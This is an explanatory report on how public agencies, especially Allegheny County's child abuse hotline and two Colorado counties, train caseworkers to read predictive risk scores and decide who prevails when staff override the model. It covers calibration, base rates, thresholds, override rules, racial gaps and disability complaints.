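# Training officials to use predictive risk scores, and deciding who prevails when they disagree with the model

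## What a risk score says and what it means to overrule one

Public agencies in many countries use statistical models to predict outcomes in individual cases, such as whether a child named in a hotline report will later have to leave home, whether a defendant will return to court, or whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year. The model produces a risk score, a number or band that shows how likely the outcome is or how the case ranks against others. The software often turns this score into a recommendation, such as to investigate or to release. A caseworker, meaning here any front-line official who decides individual cases, makes the decision. A decision against the recommendation is an override. Agencies that use these models must decide what to teach caseworkers about the scores and who prevails when a caseworker and the model disagree.

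Officials have used risk scores for about a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners for the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner a point for each of 21 favourable facts that applied, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Such tools are now routine, at least in the United States. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use them for decisions about release before trial.

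### From past records to a number

Modern models use much the same method as Burgess, but with more facts and with weights set by a computer. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes one in detail. In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, staff must decide which referrals (reports of suspected abuse or neglect) to investigate. The researchers assembled 221,519 past records from the wider Denver area, each covering one child on one referral. Each record contained data that was already in the agency's computers on the day of the call, such as ages, earlier referrals, welfare benefits and court cases. It also showed whether the child was then placed away from home within two years.

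A computer used about 70% of the records to find the weights on 460 such facts that best predicted removal. The team then tested those weights on the other 30%. For a new referral, the software looks up the same facts and applies the weights to calculate a probability of removal. A more complicated method predicted somewhat better in the test, but the team kept the simpler one because it was easier to run and interpret.

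The score staff see is a rank. The team sorted the probabilities into 20 bands, each holding 5% of referrals, so a score of 18 means the referral looks riskier than about 85% of referrals in greater Denver. It is easy to misread that score as a 90% chance of removal (18 divided by 20). Even at a score of 20, placement is far from certain. When the team scored old referrals, it found that the county had declined to investigate over 40% of the children with a 20, and that 27% of those children were referred again and went into a placement within two years. A rank also depends on the comparison group. The cut-offs come from greater Denver, so Douglas County, with its lower-risk families, has more than its share of low scores.

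Other agencies show a category. North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, has workers add up points on a form, where 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 to 13 high. A 6 therefore gets the same label as a 13 but a different label from a 5. In California, child welfare workers use a set of tools called Structured Decision Making (SDM), in which the category leads directly to a recommendation. The software recommends opening a case for families at high or very high risk and, in general, closing the file on the rest.

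"18 out of 20", "35%" and "high risk" could all describe the same family, but only the 35% gives the chance that the outcome will happen.

### Calibration

A probability of 35% is useful only if it is calibrated. In a calibrated model, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should turn out to have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019). A model can fail at this and still rank people well. *Calibration*, the paper that gives this definition, compares two models of heart disease risk, tested on 2 million British patients. The two were almost equally good at ranking. In random pairs of one patient who went on to have the disease and one who did not, each model gave the first patient the higher risk about 77% of the time. But one model's probabilities were consistently too high. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every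 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the calibrated model would have selected 110.

Models lose calibration when an agency moves them to a place where the outcome is rarer, or as populations and policies change. A display that shows only ranks hides this problem, because the top 5% of referrals would still be the top 5% even if removals halved next year.

A score that is calibrated for one outcome may not be calibrated for another. In the Denver data, Black and Hispanic children went into placements at the same rates as other children with the same score, as they should if the score is calibrated for placement. Vaithianathan and colleagues also found that children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to appear later in a death or near-death case. The figure was 5.63 for Hispanic children but only 1.40 for Black children. There were few cases and the differences may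 be due to chance, but the team was worried enough to say that screeners should know about them.

### Ten thousand referrals

In an invented example, a county receives 10,000 referrals a year, and in 5% of them, the base rate, the child will suffer the outcome that the model predicts. The model flags 60% of these cases and 10% of the others.

Put like that, as percentages, the facts invite a wrong answer. Asked how likely a flagged child is to be a true case, many people will say something near 60%, or even 90%. The same facts as counts of children look like this:

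| | Outcome happens | Outcome does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,250 flags, 300 (24%) are right. The other 950 are false alarms (false positives), and the 200 children in the second row are misses (false negatives). Lowering the cutoff would catch some of those 200 but produce more than 950 false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the model, which sorts 88.5% of the referrals correctly, because a rule of never flagging anyone would get 95% right without identifying any of the children the model is meant to find.

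The low figure of 24% comes mostly from the base rate. If the same model still flagged 60% of true cases and 10% of the others, 60% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 20%, but fewer than 6% would be right at a base rate of 1%. Munro (2004), in *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments*, showed this to child protection workers using a real screening tool. Among referrals, of which she assumed 40% were true cases, 64% of the tool's positive results would be correct. In the general population, where she put the rate of abuse at 4 per 1,000, the tool would give 262 positive results per 1,000 families, and only 3 of those, or about 1%, would be correct. (Munro's article gives this proportion as 0.12, which is ten times too high.) She recommended presenting counts instead of percentages, an idea researchers have since tested in experiments on number formats.

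### When is a risk high enough to act on?

Is it foolish to act on flags that are wrong three times out of four? That depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a referral is a true case, *b* the benefit of acting when it is, and *c* the cost of acting when it is not. Acting is worth it on average when *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

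The right-hand side is the threshold. The formula comes from medicine, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. If acting when needed does nine times as much good as acting needlessly does harm, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) starts with the threshold and works back to the ratio. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and is in effect treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

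In the invented county, with *b* at nine times *c*, investigating all the flagged referrals brings 300 × 9 = 2,700 units of benefit for 950 units of cost, so it is worth doing despite the false alarms. Investigating all 10,000 referrals is not worth doing, because it would bring 4,500 units of benefit for 9,500 units of cost. But suppose the benefit is only twice the cost, perhaps because investigations frighten families and seldom lead to help. The threshold then rises to 33%, which is above the flagged referrals' average risk of 24%, so the county would do better to leave the flagged families alone, even though the model has not changed.

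No one can act on a score without a threshold. Vickers and colleagues imagine a predicted risk of 40% and conclude that if nobody knows whether that is high or low, the model can't be used to make a decision. The data also don't establish the relative harm of the two kinds of error. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same formula, notes that clinicians typically weigh these harms subjectively and differ in how they do so. An agency that sets a cutoff has made this judgment, even if it hasn't told its caseworkers. Some apparent disagreements with a model are therefore about the cutoff. A caseworker can accept that the risk is 24% and still think that is too low to justify sending an investigator.

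### Four ways to misread a score

People treat high scores as certain. Munro reports that a student with no known risk factors asked counsellors at German health centres how likely it was that a man like him really had HIV if he tested positive. The correct answer was about 50%, because infection was so rare in his group. Of twenty counsellors, ten told him it was absolutely certain, five said 99.9%, three gave a somewhat lower figure that was still above 90%, and two avoided the question.

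The reverse mistake is to treat one outcome as a refutation. If a family scores 24% and nothing happens, that does not show that the model was wrong, since nothing should happen in 76 of 100 such families. It would count against the model if only five of a hundred families scored at 24% turned out to be true cases. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a group in which 80% reoffend does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he will either do it or not, for reasons of his own. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this sort of argument by saying that if every patient is unique, the doctor's experience of earlier patients is useless too. Hill's position seems stronger, because a caseworker who says "I've seen families like this before" is also reasoning from a group, usually a smaller one that nobody has counted.

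Agencies care about harm to children, which records do not capture well, but their models predict a recorded proxy, such as removal from home. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm and removal differ because children come to harm without any judge hearing of it, and a removal depends on what the agency and the court do as well as on what the parents do.

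An earlier version of the tool had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the family again. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), acknowledges that this outcome had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the referral, so a 15 could have referred to the risk of removal or of another report.

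Neither proxy measures present danger. Trainers in Douglas County told staff that the score reflects only what the family's history implies for the future, and nothing about the current allegation. A score of 2 therefore doesn't make a child's fresh injury less serious. The score also arrives a day after the call, too late for an emergency.

Mistaking risk for benefit may be the misreading with the largest consequences. A risk score estimates what will happen if the agency does nothing special, but the decision depends on how much difference the agency's action would make. Liu and colleagues write the first as E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without the action for a person with characteristics *X*, and the second as E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], the expected change caused by the action.

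*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) shows that the people at highest risk may not be the ones an intervention helps most. In a field experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York, randomly chosen students received reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. Using a limited budget to remind the students least likely to file did very poorly. The reminders helped most among students with a middling likelihood of filing, who needed only a prompt.

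This result comes from one very light intervention and does not generalise neatly. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined five randomized trials, on subjects including job training, class sizes, grants to poor Indian households and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Targeting people by their estimated benefit worked much better when that benefit could be estimated well, but the data from most of the trials were not good enough to do so. Risk is thus a reasonable first guess at who will benefit, and agencies use it partly because they have nothing better.

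The distinction also affects the threshold. When an action is meant to prevent the outcome that the score predicts, Djulbegovic and colleagues set the threshold at the action's harm divided by the proportion of the risk it removes. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug with a 1% chance of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking when that risk is above 10%, and if it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. If a service does nothing for families, no score is high enough to justify imposing it on them.

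### Broken legs

The American psychologist Paul Meehl wrote the classic discussion of when a person can improve on a good model by overruling it. In 1954 he compared predictions by clinicians with predictions by simple statistical rules, and found that the rules were seldom worse and often better. Later reviews have found much the same. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons in which mechanical rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in under 6%.

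Recht argues that this is close to a mathematical necessity. If a share *q* of the cases that look identical in the data have the outcome, and one predicts *p* for each of them, the average squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best prediction is therefore the group's past rate, as long as the future resembles the past. A caseworker who sees only the same data and scores some of these cases higher and others lower will do worse on average.

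An official can improve on a risk score by knowing something relevant that is not in the data. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, a paper on a tool for assessing offenders, mentions a similar case, the person who scores as high risk but is physically incapacitated. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, likewise expects some overrides in bail cases where the score leaves out relevant facts, though it treats a high rate of overrides as a warning sign.

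The usual reply is that people think they have found a broken-leg case much more often than they actually have. When a clinician insisted that a case was different, Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians are right when they say so. In the invented county, with the threshold at 10%, suppose that a caseworker dismisses 100 flagged referrals because of something the model does not know. If her reasons are worthless, 24 of the 100 will be true cases, and missing each one is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. For the dismissals to do more good than harm, fewer than 10 can be true cases, so she has to be right more than 90% of the time. The standard is far easier to meet if she instead sends an investigator to 100 families that the model did not flag, because that is justified if more than 10 of them are true cases.

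*Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* provides one count of the kind Meehl wanted. It reports that the original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the levels after staff had adjusted them. This is evidence against the overrides, but it is not conclusive. A young person whom staff move up a level may get closer supervision and stay out of trouble because of it, which makes a correct override look like a mistake. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which we see only the outcome that followed the decision actually taken.

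Another exception to Meehl's rule arises when a model is out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. A caseworker who notices that the neighbourhood has changed since the model's data ended has information that the model lacks.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means following a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Munro described the mechanism without using the term. Once staff believe a family is high risk, they notice evidence that confirms this and are slow to see evidence against it. A firm belief that a family is safe has the same effect. She added that agencies can have a motive to encourage staff to follow the instrument, because after a child's death the agency can then show that it followed every procedure.

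In Douglas County, some worried that a team would send an investigator without further thought if it saw a high score first. For four weeks, the county tried both showing the score first and showing it later. It settled on showing the score only after the team had discussed the referral and reached a decision, which the team could then revise.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, disregarding a system's output even where it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave some employment caseworkers a tool suggesting the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. This was algorithm aversion only if the tool's suggestions were better than the caseworkers' own choices. The override rate cannot show whether they were, because a caseworker who agrees with the model 95% of the time may be deferring blindly or may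 be working with an excellent model.

### Who decides when they disagree

An authority rule lays down who prevails in a disagreement, and what the person who departs from the model has to do. The main types, from weakest to strongest, are these:

- *Advice only.* The caseworker considers the score and decides freely. Douglas County works this way: staff may investigate a low score and decline to investigate a high one.
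- *Default with override.* The recommendation takes effect unless someone acts to change it. In Allegheny County some referrals carry an "auto screen-in" mark, which makes investigation the default without obliging anyone to follow it. Staff went along with the mark in 61% of such referrals between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).
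- *Reasons for departure.* The official may override but must write down why. The Oregon Administrative Rules require this of officers who change the level that a tool assigns to an offender. They leave it to each county whether a supervisor must approve as well.
- *Second approval.* Someone more senior has to agree. In North Carolina a worker may move a family up or down one level, with a reason and a supervisor's approval.
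- *One-way override.* The official may depart from the model in one direction only. California's SDM policy lets a worker raise a family's risk level by one step but never lower it.
- *Binding output.* The official has no power to depart. OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), a policy from Orange County, California, comes close for front-line staff. It instructs officers to trust the instrument and take their questions upwards, and reserves overrides for supervisors and administrators.

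Agencies combine these restrictions. California lets workers only raise the risk level, and also requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval. If missing a child in danger is much worse than a needless visit, this one-way rule makes some sense, because upward overrides need to be right far less often than downward ones to be justified. But a worker who learns a decisive fact that the model missed, and that makes a family safer than its score indicates, can't lower the risk level to reflect it.

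## Allegheny County's child abuse hotline, where a high score sets the default

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child abuse hotline in August 2016. Staff use the tool's score only to help decide whether to investigate a referral. Pennsylvania law requires them to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the score matters for the other referrals, which concern things like neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

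Before the county introduced risk scores, screeners could already look up a family's records, because the county pooled data from child welfare, the jail, mental health services and other agencies. But a search usually took 10 to 15 minutes and sometimes hours. Some screeners ran searches for fewer than half of their reports, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a study the county commissioned. When the tool's developers ran their model on old referrals, they found that staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk referrals and had turned away one in four of the children with the highest scores.

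### The rule and how it changed

A screener now takes the call, lists everyone connected with the child and clicks to generate the score. She recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Nobody else sees the score, including the investigator who visits the family and the court, so a high score can't influence what they find. Researchers can therefore use the investigator's decision to open a case as a check on the screening.

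For some referrals the score also sets a default. The conditions have changed at least twice:

| | Default is to investigate | Default is not to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2016 | Placement score of 18 or more | (none) |
| From late 2018 | Score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less, and every child 12 or older |
| As of April 2024 | Score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, and every child 7 or older |

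The county called the 2016 default a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could override it. It set the cutoff to identify as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury. In late 2018, with the second version of the model, it renamed the default the high-risk protocol and stopped applying it to referrals in which every child is 16 or older. It also added a low-risk protocol, whose criteria were narrow at first but now include much younger children. When either protocol applies, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of the score, so she can't tell an 18 from a 20. The software also fills in the default decision.

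The 2024 conditions come from a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services and appear to be the latest the county has published. The county's web page on the tool still described it as in use in October 2026 but does not give the protocols.

### What staff learned about the score

Before the launch, screeners learned how a predictive model works, what the county wanted its own model to do, and how to generate and interpret a score. Trainers walked them through the new workflow and used case scenarios to show when to look for more data and how to use the results in a decision. Two months later, 16 of the 21 screeners answered a survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, and 44% felt very well prepared and 38% somewhat prepared. When asked which part of the training had helped most, 36% named the explanation of how the county would use predictions, 29% the case scenarios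 and 21% the general introduction to predictive modelling.

A second survey, in early 2017, drew 18 replies. All 18 screeners said they were adequately prepared. Of these, 17 (94%) said they understood what the score predicted, and the same number said they understood how it should inform their decisions. The survey did not test their understanding.

Some of their colleagues were less confident. One, from the county's quality and data teams, said that trainers had to keep repeating that the score was not about the current allegation "because people forget". Another pointed out that "risk" normally meant imminent danger of serious harm to a screener, but in the tool it meant the chance of another report or a removal within two years. A screener who expects an emergency when she sees "high risk" may well decide that the tool is broken if the file is about a 15-year-old who has been skipping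 school.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, nearly five years after the tool's launch. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. They remembered some training, years before, on how to run and view the score. Few could recall anyone telling them which facts affected the score or by how much. One screener asked the researcher to explain it. The county had deliberately withheld this information because it feared staff would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

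So staff worked out for themselves what affected the score. They bet on what it would be before it appeared, and ran it with and without a particular relative to see how it changed. Many of their guesses were right, including that previous referrals, more adults on the case and younger victims raise the score.

Some of the staff's wrong guesses about the model were out of date. One screener said that the current allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a case and watched the score go up. Staff also thought that the model used welfare records. Both beliefs would have been correct in 2016, but in late 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the model and removed the welfare data.

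The survey and the interviews conflict less than they seem to. Screeners in the later study often knew that the score predicted removal within two years, and some objected that this had little to do with the decision they had to make. But they didn't know what data went into the score. Although 89% in 2017 had said they understood the data sources too, they may have overrated themselves. There had also been turnover, since four of the nine screeners in the later study had never done the job without the tool.

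Screeners need to know the model's inputs when considering an override, because otherwise they can't tell whether their own information is already included in the score. A father's prison record, for example, may be why the score is high, and a screener who then treats it as a further reason to worry would be counting it twice. Secrecy about the model also didn't entirely prevent gaming. One worker, who believed that allegation types affected the score, told Kawakami and colleagues about not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them.

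In its 2024 summary, the county lists training among its future tasks. It plans a module to teach new staff the science behind the tool, and feedback to show screeners which kinds of override improve or weaken their decisions. Researchers have also designed training materials with Allegheny in mind.

### How often supervisors refuse the default

The county's summary cites an early study, by Chouldechova and colleagues in 2018, in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. The county's own count for the first full year is higher, at 37%, and the county does not explain the difference. Figures from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services for the two years to November 2018 show how often staff turned away referrals at each level, and how often an investigation led to services:

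| Label on the referral | Staff turned away | Share of investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 39% | 45% |
| High | 53% | 41% |
| Medium | 58% | 37% |
| Low | 69% | 35% |
| No score | 77% | 29% |

The last column shows that investigators accepted for services 45% of the mandatory referrals they investigated and 35% of the low-scoring ones. This small difference is weak evidence against the tool, because staff probably investigated a low-scoring family only when something in the call worried them, so the families they visited were not typical low scorers. This is the selective labels problem again, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the 69% of low-scoring referrals that staff turned away.

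Many of the refused referrals involve teenagers with a long history in the system, whose current problem doesn't look like abuse or neglect. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that truancy doesn't put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. The county disagrees, and hospital data support its view. In that data, 0.65% of children with a placement score of 20 had a hospital visit or stay for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1.

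The supervisor therefore seems to be wrong about the risk, at least for referrals with top scores. The overrides may still have been right, since investigating the parents may do little for a teenager who is harming himself. The county comes close to conceding this in the same document, where it suggests steering such teenagers away from child protection and towards services that fit them better.

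The tool's effect on children is less clear than its effect on decisions. Stanford University's evaluation, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in 2019, compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred after it. Staff did not investigate a larger share of children after the launch, but more of those they investigated turned out to need help, meaning that the investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. Children whom staff decided not to investigate were reported again as often as before, and slightly more often if they were aged four to six, a group for which the county had also relaxed its rule on home visits. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but with only 11 screeners to study, they could have detected only a very large change.

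The default also has no effect until someone runs the score. In late 2017, short of staff and facing more calls, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious the allegation sounded before running the score. When they ran it a week or two later, some referrals in the "not serious" pile came out as high risk. The county admits it was lucky to notice, and it now monitors how long each step takes.

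### When the software showed the wrong scores

For part of the tool's first period of use, some of the scores it showed were wrong. Faulty database queries made the software read some facts about a family as zero, so a child with earlier referrals could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, because showing screeners false scores on purpose would be unethical. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. After they removed the referrals on which staff had no choice or no score, 11,802 were left.

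Staff's decisions followed the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the displayed scores. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services but only 15% of the second, so staff seem to have been right to investigate the first group more often.

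Staff were less good at discounting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all the referrals marked mandatory, and 57% of the ones that should not have had the mark. (The 66% includes the wrongly marked referrals, so the gap between rightly and wrongly marked ones was larger than nine percentage points.)

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the loop can guard against a machine's errors. Their results are good evidence that screeners weren't simply following the score, but weaker evidence that they spotted bad scores and overruled them. The fault affected only what reached the model, so the family's file was still correct. A screener who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the file would therefore match the correct score, which summarises the same file, more closely than the faulty one. Her decisions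 would produce the same pattern in the data without her having noticed any errors.

Some screeners did work somewhat like this. In the 2017 survey, 28% said they never or almost never used the score in their recommendations, and three explained that they had decided before running it. But 13 of the 18 said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and two more said they frequently did. The fault was probably still present, so some of these complaints were presumably correct.

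Before the tool's launch, staff investigated 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the mandatory mark. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the change to the tool. But they also report that staff investigated about the same share of referrals that should have received the mark whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the display caused the rise, the investigation rate should not have risen for referrals with falsely low scores.

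Other changes the county made at the same time may be part of the answer. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for the supervisor, began rating each child's risk and safety themselves and recommending a decision. The county also changed its rules on home visits. The 13-point rise is therefore a doubtful measure of the effect of the score and the default. The county wrote in 2019 that its defaults had only minimally increased agreement with the model.

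Scores in this episode were also "wrong" only in the sense that they differed from what the model would have given with correct inputs. They weren't compared with what later happened to the children. Staff compensated for missing facts that they could look up. That is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show whether staff can improve on a model that is working properly, which is the harder test and the one Meehl's broken-leg example is about.

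Kawakami and colleagues heard of cases in which staff overrode the score. In one, staff overrode a high score because it seemed to come from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, staff investigated despite a low score because the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative who wasn't in the data. Both decisions sound sensible, but the study looked at how staff reasoned, not how the children fared, so it can't show how often such overrides are right.

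Today's screeners might not do as well if the fault came back, because those of 2016 had learned to read a file before there was any score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, finds that less experienced workers follow the score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without it. Following it closely may improve decisions when the score is right, but would be a weakness if the fault recurred. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same worry and suggest that new staff may need training in how to use the other sources.

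They also suspect that the sparse display may have helped. If the tool had listed the facts behind each score, staff might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the list and not opened the file. This complicates the case for showing screeners more of the model's inputs, which many of them asked Kawakami and colleagues for. It might be better to teach staff about the inputs in training and leave them to look up the facts of each case, though neither study tested that.

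### Racial gaps with and without discretion

Two studies of the hotline seem to contradict each other. One finds that screeners reduced the tool's racial disparities, and the other finds that the tool reduced racial disparities in screeners' decisions.

The model does not use race, but it uses facts that correlate with race, such as criminal records. Through 2017, 47% of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39% of white children. Investigating everyone above a cutoff in that range would therefore have reached a larger share of Black children than of white children. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) find a smaller racial gap in the staff's decisions than the tool would have produced on its own.

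In one example, from a summary on the blog of the research lab GroupLens (2022), a worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and disregarded a prison term from ten years earlier as no longer relevant. However, the county has never let the tool decide alone, so the comparison is with a hypothetical system, and the size of the gap depends on the cutoff assumed for that system.

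Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compare racial gaps in decisions that staff made with and without the tool. The gaps might have changed over those years for other reasons, so they use a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much more the gaps changed among referrals that the tool affects than among referrals that it doesn't. They estimate that the tool cut the gap in investigation rates from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 among the highest-risk referrals, and the gap in removal rates from 4.3 points to 1.2 among families whom the county investigated.

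Two of the three authors belonged to the team that built the tool, so confirmation from other researchers is useful. A second Stanford evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, used a different method and also found that the gaps had narrowed. They estimated that the screening gap shrank by 32% overall, compared with 46% in the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

Both findings can be true because they use different comparisons. Staff who used the score had a smaller racial gap than the score would have had on its own or than staff had without it. This is about the best argument from Allegheny for advisory scores.

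A smaller racial gap does not by itself mean better decisions. In the first Stanford evaluation, the gap in opened cases narrowed partly because investigators opened more cases on white families, while the rate at which staff investigated Black children fell only slightly. This is an improvement if the white children needed help they would otherwise have missed, but if they didn't, the county intervened needlessly in more families.

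### Pressure to agree, and the work of disagreeing

The supervisor is formally free to decide, but several staff told Kawakami and colleagues that it didn't feel that way. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they had overridden the high-risk default. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but in some months they felt they had overridden it too often. Some said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgment, and one said they didn't want to be "accused of not using the tool".

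The score could influence screeners even when it was too low to trigger the default. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score that was below the default's threshold.

Disagreeing also takes work, because anyone who overrides the high-risk default must explain why in writing. The tool's designers hoped this would make people stop and think, but staff found it tedious and often heard nothing back. When they did get a reply, it tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped commenting, and staff believed that they disagreed less often than before. This also hurts the county, because the written reasons are one of its few records of information that staff had and the model lacked.

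The county had anticipated the charge. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services questions and answers, it addresses whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". It says that supervisors have full discretion, that they sent only 63% of mandatory referrals to investigation in the first full year, and that staff investigated about 30% of even the lowest-scoring ones. These figures show that staff didn't always follow the score, but some may still have given in on some cases, as staff described. The same document discusses whether to take "a stronger approach" to increase agreement on very high and very low scores, so staff who sensed that managers wanted fewer overrides were right.

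### Disability and the federal inquiry

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool and concluded that choices in its design amounted to policy decisions. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, they objected that the tool used behavioural health records, which often reveal a disability, and so marked disabled parents as risky. They also objected that one person's record could raise the assessed risk for others in the family, and that there was no way to amend past data.

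The county removed most of the behavioural health records from the model in 2018. This partly addresses the concern about disabled parents, although the county did it because agencies kept changing how they recorded diagnoses. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the revised model gave a small positive weight to records of substance abuse and a small negative weight to records of neurotic disorders, so a mental health record does not always raise a family's score.

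The county's 2024 summary also reviews a study in which parents, lawyers and social workers criticised such tools, and describes their concerns as apparently unjustified. But its evidence on fairness is about race. The three studies it compares measure gaps between Black and white children, not how disabled parents fare. Overrides also give disabled parents little protection. A screener could discount an old diagnosis, as the worker in the GroupLens example discounted an old prison term, but she would first have to know that the diagnosis had affected the score, and she doesn't get that information from her training or her screen.

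The US Justice Department took an interest after the Associated Press investigated the tool. Lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged people to submit formal complaints, the AP reported in a story carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). A lawyer then filed a complaint for a couple named Hackney, alleging unlawful disability discrimination, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* She also filed or helped with similar claims involving mental health conditions and addiction for two other families in the county.

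The department does not appear to have announced an outcome. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article hostile to such tools, described the inquiry in July 2026 as still open after three and a half years, with no public findings. Another federal department had just finished taking applications for $6 million in grants to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare, including at hotlines.

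## Field trials of advisory scores in American child protection

Allegheny County introduced a score, a default and several other changes at about the same time, so the effect of the score alone is hard to isolate. It is easier to isolate in two Colorado counties, Douglas and Larimer, which each ran a trial that randomized whether the risk score appeared. Caseworkers in both counties are free to ignore the score.

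The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology developed Douglas County's tool with the county and supplied the scores for the Larimer trial. Other academics evaluated both. In each county, a small team of caseworkers discusses new referrals and decides whether to send an investigator.

### A score that arrives after the decision

Douglas County began a year-long trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and let researchers film the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), none of whom had helped to develop the tool, analyse transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals.

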